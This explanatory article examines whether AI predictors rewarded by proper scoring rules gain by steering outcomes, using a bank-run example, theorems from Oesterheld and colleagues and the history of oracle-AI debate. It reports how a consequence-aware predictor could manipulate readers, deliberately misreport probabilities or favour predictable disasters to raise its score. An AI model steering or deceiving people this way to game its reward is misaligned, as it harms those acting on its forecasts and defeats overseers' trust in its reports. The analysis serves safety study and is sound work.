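# Do predictors scored on accuracy have an incentive to make the world more predictable?

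## What happens when a forecast can change the outcome it describes?

Some forecasts change the events they describe. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their savings, which can make the bank fail. Other forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that they make the predicted outcome less likely. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the biblical example of Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived.

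AI safety researchers took up the subject because one proposed design for powerful AI is a predictor, a system whose only output is a forecast. The literature also calls it an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Such a system looks easier to control than one that moves money or runs machinery, but people act on its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Hudson and Treutlein, describes a hypothetical, highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. Either a rise or a fall would come true if the oracle forecast it, because people would buy or sell in response and move prices in that direction. The paper also points to real betting markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic or research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and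 a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so the number can influence who gets in touch.

If designers reward the system only for accuracy, which of several accurate forecasts it gives depends on how the reward varies between outcomes and on whether training leads the system to take its own influence into account.

### How to grade a forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the probabilities it announced and what then happened. The rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance gets its best expected score only by announcing 70%.

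- The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61, and exaggerating to 90% lowers it to −0.76.
- The quadratic rule pays twice the probability given to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Reporting 70% has an expected score of 0.58, and exaggerating to 90% lowers it to 0.50.

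A forecaster who says 50% to be safe also loses points under both rules. The logarithmic rule matters most for AI because, with its sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

The guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the example, the chance of rain stayed at 70% whatever the forecaster announced. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They describe the forecaster's influence with a response function, f, which gives the probabilities the forecaster believes the outcomes will have once forecast p is public. If the forecaster's beliefs are correct, these are the actual probabilities. For rain, f is constant because every forecast leads to 70%, but for a bank, f may vary with the forecast.

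When f is not constant, the expected score for announcing p is S(p, f(p)). The forecast p affects this score both as the report being graded and as a cause of the outcome it is graded against. The technical literature calls the score-maximising forecast "performatively optimal".

A self-fulfilling forecast equals the probabilities it brings about, so that f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f. The everyday sense is slightly different. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely when somebody makes it. Under the fixed-point definition, the 70% forecast for rain is also self-fulfilling, even though nobody's behaviour affected whether it rained, because a forecast only has to remain correct after everyone has heard it.

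Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty because, if f(p) can be far from p, a reader who sees a forecast of 20% learns very little about the actual danger.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Their main illustration is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If p is the announced probability of a run, the actual probability is

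f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product in brackets is zero at exactly three places, p = 10%, 60% and 90%, and there f(p) = p. Everywhere else the announcement is wrong by the size of the second term:

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
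| 100% | 94.6% |

So a forecaster who knows f perfectly can honestly give any of three answers. The three cases differ in what the depositors read in the newspaper, but the bank's loans and reserves are the same in each, and nothing about them makes one answer more correct than another.

The three answers differ in what happens after a small error. Suppose the newspaper announces 50%, sees that the actual probability is 47.6%, announces that instead, and keeps correcting itself this way. Each correction lowers the forecast until it settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it rises to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% also comes true, but any small miss grows with each correction. A forecaster who only corrects past errors therefore ends up at 10% or 90%, depending on where it started, without preferring either outcome.

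### When does a self-fulfilling forecast exist?

For a question with two outcomes, a self-fulfilling forecast exists whenever f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. When the forecast is 0%, the actual probability must be at or above it, and when the forecast is 100%, the actual probability must be at or below it. Since neither number jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

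This applies even to self-defeating forecasts. If each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the actual probability by one point, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 90% produces a probability of 10%, but a forecast of 50% produces a probability of 50%.

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a donor who can give up to £2,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor gives £1 more than the prediction, or nothing if the prediction exceeds £1,999,999, so every prediction is wrong.

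The number of self-fulfilling forecasts depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose that moving the forecast by ten points always moves the actual probability by less than ten, meaning the slope of f stays below 1 in size. Then two different forecasts cannot both be self-fulfilling. If 20% and 50% both were, moving the forecast by 30 points would have to move the actual probability by 30 points, which is more than the assumption allows. This is Banach's fixed point theorem, which adds that repeated correction leads to the single correct forecast from any starting point. The limit of one self-fulfilling forecast doesn't apply to the bank run, because depositors overreact in the middle of the range, where raising the announced forecast from 50% to 75% moves the actual probability by almost 30 points.

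Weak influence guarantees that there is only one correct forecast, but there can also be only one when influence is stronger. If f(p) = 1 − p, the probability of the event changes by as much as the forecast does, yet the only correct forecast is 1/2. For a yes-or-no question with a continuous f, there can be several correct forecasts only if, over at least part of the range, people respond to a higher forecast in ways that raise the probability of the event by at least as much as the forecast rose.

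### The argument in four steps

Some researchers infer from this that a powerful predictor scored on accuracy would push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict and terrible for people. Their argument has four steps.

1. For some questions, several different forecasts would each come true once announced.
2. Among those forecasts, an accuracy score pays most for the one whose outcome is easiest to predict.
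3. The outcomes that are easiest to predict are bad for people.
4. A trained predictor chooses its forecast by the score that the forecast will earn, with the forecast's effect on the outcome included.

The conclusion needs all four, and the support for them is of quite different kinds.

The bank run proves that the first step is possible, but it doesn't show how often real response functions have that shape, which depends on how much people trust a forecast and what they do about it. Armstrong doubted that strong cases are common. Most donors, to use his example, do not base their gifts on other people's predictions, and he thought that genuine self-fulfilling forecasts, notably in politics, tend to occur where the outcome could easily have gone either way anyway. He made an exception for forecasts that suggest a new course of action.

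The second step is mathematical and centers on entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. Of the bank's three correct forecasts, the 60% forecast is closest to a coin toss and earns the lowest score.

The third step of the argument is about the world, and the bank example does not support it, because one of the two more confident forecasts is the one under which a run probably never happens. Hudson and Treutlein base the step on a brief remark. "Life is fairly chaotic," they write, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. They offer this as a possibility but do not derive it.

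The fourth step is about what training produces, which the mathematics of scoring rules cannot settle. For most of their paper, Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that knows f and reports whatever maximises its expected score. Their results follow for such a forecaster, but whether a training process yields one is a separate question. Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor consequence-aware if it takes the effects of its own forecast into account when choosing that forecast, and consequence-blind if it does not. A consequence-blind predictor may still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast, much as the self-correcting newspaper does, but it does not select that forecast for the score.

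### Where the argument came from

An early version appeared on LessWrong in 2012. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a non-profit devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which works out the best action and carries it out, and a tool, which only shows that action to the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. He distinguished tools from oracles, which in the discussions he had seen were agents trapped in a box.

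In the comments, one participant argued that oracles are dangerous because they have an implicit drive to issue the forecasts most likely to be correct, and a sufficiently powerful one can model the effect of issuing each forecast. Together these would produce self-fulfilling prophecies chosen without regard for human values. Another participant objected that this requires a very specific architecture, one that evaluates an answer by the results of giving it, and that engineers were more likely to build a system that looks for the correct answer without considering the act of announcing it. The reply was that a general-purpose predictor might take its own behaviour into account by default, since that behaviour is an ordinary part of the world and the predictor has plenty of data about it. Much of the later disagreement about the fourth step already appears in these comments.

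Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, had proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. When another researcher, Paul Christiano, asked whether the design needed a reward function, Armstrong concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (May 2019) that a simple sequence predictor could do the same job. His post on the perverse donor argued that self-fulfilling forecasts can be arbitrarily bad and sketched how a predictor might come to exploit them. Armstrong thought that a simple system without a good model of the world would probably never find a highly manipulative forecast. He worried more about a gradual process in which a predictor learns which of its routine forecasts help make themselves come true, and so becomes skilled at manipulating its readers.

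Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" appeared on LessWrong on 15 October 2019. Two days later, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Maxwell (2019) asked how such a system would represent itself. Maxwell considered the case in which the system's model of the world includes the Predict-O-Matic as just another object that seems to make accurate predictions.

Hudson and Treutlein, who also co-wrote the paper with the bank run example, later traced the worry to training. They consider an oracle that learns from historical records, none of which include events affected by its own forecasts. A consequence-blind system and a consequence-aware one can fit these records equally well and differ in their forecasts only when people begin to act on them. This is what "underspecification" refers to in their title. They judged that full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default,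 and that nobody yet knew how to structure training to make it more likely. The objector of 2012 had instead expected a predictor to ignore its own influence unless somebody deliberately built it to do otherwise.

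## Why does an accuracy score favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another?

The bank's three self-fulfilling forecasts are equally honest, but they earn different scores because of the same property that makes a scoring rule reward honesty.

### The score of an honest forecast

For a yes-or-no question, p is the probability a forecaster announces and q is the actual probability. If the forecaster announces 90%, the scoring rule fixes one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. The expected score is the average of the two, weighted by q and 1 − q, so plotting it against q gives a straight line. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score for a 90% announcement is 0.82 when q is 90%, 0.50 when q is 70% and 0.34 when q is 60%.

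Every possible announcement has its own line. A rule is proper if, at each q, no line is higher than the one for the honest announcement, p = q. Call that greatest height G(q), the expected score of an honest forecast. Since G follows the top edge of a family of straight lines, it must be convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Each announcement's line touches the curve at the point where the announcement would be honest and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. With g(p) for its slope,

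S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p).

Gneiting and Raftery proved in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) that every proper scoring rule has this form, apart from some that allow infinite scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy had described in 1956 the general form for a finite number of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, p and q become lists of probabilities, g(p) becomes a list of slopes, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its curve has no straight stretches.

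For a self-fulfilling forecast, q = f(p) = p. The second term is then zero and the expected score is just G(p).

In ordinary forecasting q is fixed, so the best available score is G(q) and the rest of the curve doesn't matter. A forecaster whose announcement changes q can reach several points on the curve, some with higher scores than others.

For the logarithmic rule, G is the sum of p ln p over the outcomes, or negative entropy. For the quadratic rule, G is the sum of the squared probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic G rises from −0.69 at even odds to 0 at certainty, and the quadratic G rises from 0.5 to 1.

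Weather forecasters have long had to deal with correct forecasts scoring higher when the question is easy. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different places or seasons mixes up a forecaster's skill with how easy the weather is to forecast, which they call "intrinsic predictability". Meteorologists often correct for this with a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement on a simple reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. However, this division generally makes a proper scoring rule improper.

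### Scores for the bank's three forecasts

For the bank run, G gives these expected scores:

| Announced and actual probability of a run | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 0.82 | −0.325 |

The 60% forecast scores 0.30 worse under the quadratic rule and 0.35 worse under the logarithmic rule. By comparison, exaggerating a 70% chance of rain to 90% lowers the expected score by only 0.08 and 0.15 under the same rules, so a forecaster would gain more by moving the bank away from 60% than it would lose by a fairly serious misreport.

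The forecasts of near-certain safety and near-certain panic tie because a 10% chance of a run is exactly as uncertain as a 10% chance of no run, and neither rule counts the harm a bank failure would do to depositors. The tie depends on the numbers in the example. If the self-fulfilling panic forecast were a 95% chance of a run instead of 90%, its quadratic score would be 0.905 and it would beat the calm forecast. If instead the calm forecast were a 5% chance of a run, it would win by the same margin. So these rules favour predictability, and they favour disaster only where disaster is the more predictable outcome.

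### Why a forecast between two others never wins

The result for the 60% forecast holds under any strictly proper scoring rule, not only these two. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in an appendix that, under any such rule, if a self-fulfilling forecast is a weighted average of other self-fulfilling forecasts, it scores lower than at least one of them.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose that p is a weighted average of other self-fulfilling forecasts. For the bank, 60% equals 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 90%.
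2. Because G is strictly convex, its value at an average is lower than the average of its values. G(60%) is therefore less than 0.375 × G(10%) + 0.625 × G(90%). Under the quadratic rule this says that 0.52 is less than 0.82.
3. Each forecast is self-fulfilling, so each G is the score that the forecast actually earns. If the average of the other scores exceeds the score of p, at least one of those scores must exceed it too.

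The best self-fulfilling forecast must therefore be an extreme point of the set, one that is not a weighted average of the others. A yes-or-no question has at most two extreme points, the lowest and highest self-fulfilling forecasts. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the candidates are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the self-fulfilling ones. Suppose (80%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 80%, 10%), (10%, 10%, 80%) and an even three-way split would all come true if announced. The even split is the average of the other three, so it cannot be the best.

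A strictly convex curve reaches any given height at most twice, so a strictly proper rule can give the same expected score to at most two self-fulfilling forecasts for a yes-or-no question. A designer could make all the self-fulfilling forecasts tie by giving the same score whatever happens, but then the forecaster would have no reason to be honest, even about the rain.

However, an extreme point of the set need not be an extreme probability. If the self-fulfilling forecasts for some question were 30%, 40% and 50%, the proposition would rule out 40% but not 50%, the least predictable of the three. Under the quadratic rule, 30% scores highest, with 0.58 against 0.52 for 40% and 0.50 for 50%, but that follows from the shape of the rule, not from the proposition.

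### How an asymmetric rule breaks the tie

The quadratic and logarithmic rules are symmetric, meaning that swapping the outcome labels leaves the scores unchanged, so 10% and 90% tie. For a yes-or-no question, the honest score under every symmetric strictly proper rule is lowest at 50% and rises as the forecast moves toward 0% or 100%. All such rules therefore rank self-fulfilling forecasts by their distance from 50%.

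A proper rule does not have to be symmetric. Gneiting and Raftery point out that any strictly convex function G that isn't symmetric produces an asymmetric rule, and they cite Winkler's argument from the 1990s that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

The simplest way to make an accuracy score favour one outcome over another is to add a payment that depends only on the outcome. Suppose that the newspaper's AI earns its quadratic score plus a bonus of 0.1 whenever there is no run. If the forecast had no influence, the announcement would not affect the bonus, and the AI would still do best by forecasting honestly. But the forecast does influence the bank, so the expected bonus is 0.09 after a forecast of 10%, 0.04 after 60% and 0.01 after 90%. The totals are 0.91, 0.56 and 0.83, and the calm forecast now scores highest. If the bonus were paid when there is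 a run, the panic forecast would score highest. The bonus gives the AI a reason to choose a forecast for its effect on the bank only when the forecast has influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues designed a more strongly asymmetric rule to keep score-maximising forecasts close to accurate. In its simplest version, G(p) = 2eᵖ. This curve rises all the way from 0% to 100%, so the highest self-fulfilling forecast always scores highest, whatever the event is. If p is the probability of a run, the bank's three forecasts score 2.21, 3.64 and 4.92. The panic forecast scores highest, and the 60% forecast beats the 10% forecast even though it is much less certain. If the designer defines p as the probability of no run, the scores become 4.92, 2.98 and 2.21, and the calm forecast scores highest.

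The second step of the argument therefore needs a qualification. An accuracy score favours the self-fulfilling forecast with the highest G, which is the forecast with the lowest entropy only under some rules. With three or more outcomes, even two symmetric rules can favour different forecasts. Suppose that forecasts of (50%, 50%, 0%) and (70%, 15%, 15%) are both self-fulfilling. The logarithmic rule gives them scores of −0.69 and −0.82, so it favours the first, which excludes one outcome. The quadratic rule gives them 0.50 and 0.54, so it favours the second, which has a clear favourite. Developers train large language models on the logarithmic rule, so entropy is the relevant measure for these models, provided that training produces a predictor that chooses forecasts by their score at all.

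### Forecasts of a quantity

Many forecasts are of a number, such as a price or a temperature, and the usual penalty is the squared error. If the forecast is x and the outcome is Y, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = (E[Y] − x)² + Var(Y).

The first part is the squared bias, which is zero when the forecast equals the average outcome. The second is the variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around their average. A forecaster can change the variance only if it has influence over the outcome. Once such a forecaster's bias is zero, it can reduce the penalty further only by lowering the variance.

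Suppose that a trusted analyst could make either of two share price forecasts come true on average. After a forecast of $100, the price would average $100 with a standard deviation of $10. After a forecast of $40, it would average $40 with a standard deviation of $1. If the analyst is penalised by squared error, the expected penalty is 100 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The score therefore favours the $40 forecast, and it does not count the loss to shareholders.

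*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the same split applies to yes-or-no questions if the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The expected penalty of a perfectly correct forecast is then the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. This is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and about 0.19 for one with a 25% chance. Each of the bank's quadratic scores is 1 minus twice the variance, and the variances are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09.

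A forecaster can also announce a whole distribution for the number instead of a single value. The logarithmic rule then pays the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed value, where density means probability per unit of the quantity. Meteorologists often prefer the continuous ranked probability score. It takes every possible threshold, compares the forecast probability of falling below that threshold with what happened, and adds up the squared errors. If the outcome follows a normal distribution and the forecast is exactly right, the expected scores depend only on the standard deviation:

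| Standard deviation of the outcome | Squared error, sign reversed | Logarithmic score | Continuous ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | −3.72 | −5.64 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.42 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

All three scores improve as the spread narrows, but by different amounts. Cutting the standard deviation from 10 to 1 removes 99% of the squared error, so further narrowing can remove only the remaining 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same cut gains ln 10, about 2.3, and going from 1 to 0.1 gains another 2.3. The logarithmic score has no upper limit here, so a forecaster with enough influence would always gain by making the quantity more predictable.

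Scores that give unlimited rewards for concentrated forecasts have caused trouble even when the forecasts didn't influence the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 competition in which entrants submitted probability densities for values drawn from a limited set of numbers. The logarithmic score rewarded them for putting artificially high spikes of density on those numbers.

### Getting sharper by changing the outcome

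*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states a maxim among statisticians that a good probability forecaster maximises sharpness subject to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts say, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, so the maxim favours the calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are most concentrated.

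The paper illustrates this with simulated weather. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster knows only the long-run record and always forecasts a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The ideal forecaster observes μ and forecasts the true distribution. Both pass the standard calibration check, but the ideal forecaster is sharper, and its average logarithmic score is about 0.35 (half of ln 2) higher.

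The ideal forecaster gained that 0.35 by knowing more, which is the only way to gain it in the paper's framework, because forecasts there don't affect the distribution of outcomes. If forecasts do affect it, a forecaster can gain the same 0.35 without new information by choosing the forecast that halves the variance of the outcome. Someone who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes would find the forecasts well calibrated and sharper than before, just as if the forecaster had become more skilful.

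Calibration alone gives no reason to choose one self-fulfilling forecast over another. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor that influences outcomes can pass a very demanding set of calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. In his example, no alternative he compares it with has a larger squared error. He considers this a weakness of calibration as a goal, because the predictor could do better by steering people towards a different pattern of behaviour. AI safety researchers, by contrast, worry that a predictor might succeed in steering people this way.

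*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, distinguishes two ways a predictor can improve its score. It can learn, by fitting its forecasts to the world as it is under the present forecasts, or steer, by changing the world so that its new forecasts fit better. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies this distinction to firms. A firm that takes its own influence into account can lower its prediction error by steering its customers "towards more predictable behavior".

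The bank example shows that the two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose the newspaper has been announcing a 60% chance of a run, with a quadratic score of 0.52, and considers announcing 90%. If depositors went on behaving as they do now, the 90% forecast would score only 0.34, which is 0.18 lower. But depositors would react to the forecast, raising the probability of a run to 90% and the score by 0.48, to 0.82. A newspaper that took this reaction into account would gain 0.30 by publishing the 90% forecast, which it would reject if it considered only present behaviour.

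## Would a predictor give up accuracy to make the outcome more predictable?

A newspaper that switches from a 60% forecast to a 90% forecast still publishes a correct forecast. But a forecaster that accounts for its own influence on the outcome has no reason to limit itself to correct forecasts. It can announce any probability from 0% to 100%, and the one with the highest expected score is usually wrong.

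### A single harmless forecast

Consider a question whose only self-fulfilling forecast is 60%, and suppose that this outcome is harmless. Readers respond mildly, so that each ten points added to the forecast raise the actual probability by four:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6).

Under the quadratic rule, the expected score for announcing p is

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − 2(p − f(p))².

The first part of the expected score is the score an honest forecast of the resulting probability would get, and it rises as the outcome becomes more certain. The second part is the penalty for forecasting a different probability.

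| Announced | Actual | First part | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.539 | 0.007 | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.029 | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.065 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

The highest-scoring forecast is 80%, which is twelve points too high. Even a forecaster that claims certainty and is wrong about a quarter of the time scores as well as an honest one.

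The forecaster moves away from 60% because a small exaggeration carries almost no penalty. Announcing 61% raises the actual probability to 60.4%. That adds 0.0016 to the first part of the score, while the penalty for the error of 0.6 percentage points is only 0.00007. The gain is roughly proportional to the size of the exaggeration and the penalty to its square, so the penalty matches the gain only when the exaggeration is larger. Under the logarithmic rule, this happens at a smaller exaggeration, and the best announcement is about 73%, with an actual probability of 65%.

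This misbehaviour is easier to detect than a choice between several correct forecasts, which leaves the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Out of a hundred events forecast at 80%, only about 68 would happen, three standard deviations fewer than the 80 an honest forecaster would expect.

### How common is this?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove three results about it. Their Proposition 1 covers every strictly proper scoring rule and every forecast p* that gives all the outcomes some chance. For each such pair there is a response function with slope below 1 that has p* as its only self-fulfilling forecast, and under which some other forecast p′ scores higher:

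S(p′, f(p′)) > S(p*, f(p*)).

The proof starts from an extreme world in which every forecast comes true. There, because G is strictly convex, some p′ beats p*. Now add a slight pull back towards p*, so that

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

For any α above zero, only p* remains self-fulfilling. But when α is small, p′ is only slightly inaccurate, and the score changes smoothly with α, so p′ still scores higher than p*. For example, with p* = 60% and α = 0.1, announcing 90% makes the actual probability 87%. The quadratic score is 0.772, compared with 0.52 for the honest prediction of 60%.

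That proves only that such cases exist. Theorem 2 says that they are the normal case wherever forecasts have influence. For a yes-or-no question, the expected score changes with the announcement at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p),

where g is the slope of G, as before, and a prime marks a rate of change. At a self-fulfilling forecast the first term vanishes, which leaves f′(p)g(p). A forecast strictly between 0% and 100% can have the highest score only if the whole expression is zero there. So either f′(p) = 0, meaning that readers don't respond to small changes in the forecast, or g(p) = 0, meaning that the forecast sits at the very bottom of the curve G. For a symmetric rule the bottom is at 50%. Either would be a coincidence. The theorem makes this precise by drawing f at random from a family of smooth functions whose values and slopes are spread out enough that no exact combination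 has a positive probability. With probability 1, no self-fulfilling forecast short of certainty then maximises the score.

"With probability 1" is weaker than it sounds, because the random draw excludes by assumption any question that the forecast cannot influence, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. For these questions, f′(p) = 0 everywhere. Many of the questions people ask forecasters are close to this kind.

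A forecaster who can make the outcome certain is also an exception. If announcing 100% guarantees the event, that forecast is correct and earns the highest possible score under the quadratic rule, so the forecaster has no need to misreport. The inaccuracy appears when the forecaster can influence the outcome but can't make it certain.

Proposition 3 concerns how far the best announcement can be from the only self-fulfilling one. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate it in their supplement with a function that, for forecasts up to 80%, is

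f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p,

and that stays at 80% for higher forecasts. Only 80% is self-fulfilling. But every forecast below it very nearly comes true, and an announcement of 0% leads to a probability of 2.4%. Under the quadratic rule, announcing 0% earns 0.952 and announcing 80% earns 0.68. The forecaster is off by only 2.4 points, yet the event has gone from likely to rare. The proposition says that, for any strictly proper rule on a yes-or-no question, functions with slopes just below 1 can push the best announcement almost the whole way from one end of the scale to the other.

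Limiting a predictor to questions with only one self-fulfilling forecast, and checking that this forecast is harmless, is not a sufficient safeguard if the predictor maximises its score. The safeguard relies on the predictor always reporting self-fulfilling forecasts, which a score-maximising predictor may not do. The first step of the argument, that several forecasts would each come true, is also less essential than it looked. Several correct forecasts make the incentive stronger and harder to detect, but influence over the outcome is enough to create it.

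### The bank run again

Among the bank's self-fulfilling forecasts, 10% and 90% tied under both standard scoring rules. The tie disappears when the newspaper's AI can announce any number. The figures below are calculated from the paper's function f.

| Rule | Best reassuring forecast | Score | Best alarming forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3% (actual 8.2%) | 0.844 | 100% (actual 94.6%) | 0.892 |
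| Logarithmic | 5.5% (actual 8.6%) | −0.301 | 97% (actual 94%) | −0.252 |

Under the quadratic rule, the AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. Under the logarithmic rule, it stops short of certainty because that rule gives a score of minus infinity when something happens that the forecast had ruled out. Its best-scoring forecast is still one that leads to a panic.

The reason is that exaggerated alarm makes these depositors' behaviour more predictable than exaggerated calm does. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% makes a run 4.6 points more likely, while lowering it from 10% to 0% makes a run only 1.9 points less likely. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the function would be the mirror image and the best forecast would be that a run is impossible. The example therefore gives no general reason to expect disaster, but it shows that an apparently neutral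 score can favour one because of details of human behaviour that the designer may not know.

### How large are the errors?

Setting the rate of change of the score to zero gives the size of the error at the best announcement, for a yes-or-no question and a forecast short of certainty:

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The error equals the slope of f, which measures the strength of the forecaster's influence, multiplied by a number that depends on the scoring rule. For the quadratic rule that number is p − 1/2, so the error is at most half the slope. For the logarithmic rule the error is at most about 22% of the slope. With a slope of 0.4, the error can therefore be at most 20 points under the quadratic rule and about 9 under the logarithmic rule. The errors in the first example were 12 and 8. Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues extends the bound to forecasts of certainty and to any number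 of outcomes. Theorem 4 adds that if the slope never exceeds some L below 1, the forecast's distance from the self-fulfilling forecast is at most the error divided by 1 − L.

If the slope of f is 0.01, the quadratic rule allows an error of at most half a percentage point. A forecaster with very little influence over the outcome of each question therefore has almost nothing to gain by misreporting on any one of them.

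An error of half a percentage point can still matter when the event is rare. Suppose that the only self-fulfilling forecast of some accident is 1% and the slope is 0.4. The best announcement under the logarithmic rule is then about 0.19%, while the actual probability is 0.68%, so the forecast understates the danger by a factor of three and a half. The paper's supplement also reports that errors stay high near both ends of the range when measured in log odds, a scale on which the step from 1% to 0.1% is large.

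Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with linear response functions to see how large the errors might typically be. For yes-or-no questions, they varied the slope and the position of the fixed point. The worst errors they found matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5 and shrank for steeper slopes. With a steeper slope, the outcome follows the forecast more closely, and the forecaster cannot announce more than 100%.

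They also tried questions with five outcomes, under the quadratic rule. For each simulated world, they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome the forecaster might announce as certain. A mixed forecast produced a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 worlds and were left with 948, because the program failed to find an answer within two minutes for the other 52.

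| Distance of the best forecast from | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the actual probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| the self-fulfilling forecast | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between two lists of probabilities. A forecast that wrongly shifts seven percentage points from one outcome to another is about 0.10 away from the truth. The strength of the forecaster's influence explained only part of the variation in inaccuracy, with a correlation of 0.31. The self-fulfilling forecast's distance from an even split had a correlation of 0.41 with inaccuracy, which fits the formula, since the incentive to exaggerate is weakest near the minimum of G.

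The paper offers 0.100 only as a first indication from a toy model, so I don't treat it as an estimate for real predictors.

The simulated forecaster is extremely influential and knows exactly how the world will respond. It can replace one random distribution with another by announcing a different outcome as certain. Linear response functions of this kind nearly always have a single self-fulfilling forecast, so they cannot reproduce anything like the bank run. The simulations do show that when influence is this strong, errors of several points can occur without a specially constructed response function.

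### Forecasts that defeat themselves, and fines for lying

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studied the same problem for yes-or-no questions with two response functions. In the "drift" model, the actual probability moves partway from its original value towards the forecast. The example with the 80% announcement uses this model with an original probability of 60% and a drift of 0.4.

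In the "reversion" model, confident forecasts make the outcome less certain. Chan's example is an election in which supporters of the predicted winner stay at home. If the event has an original probability of 90%, the response function is

f(p) = 0.9 − 1.6(p − 0.5)²,

and the self-fulfilling forecast is about 78%. Under the quadratic rule, however, the best announcement is about 70%, after which the event happens 83% of the time. Here the forecaster understates its confidence, because a bolder forecast would make the election closer and harder to predict. A score-maximiser's errors therefore need not look like overconfidence.

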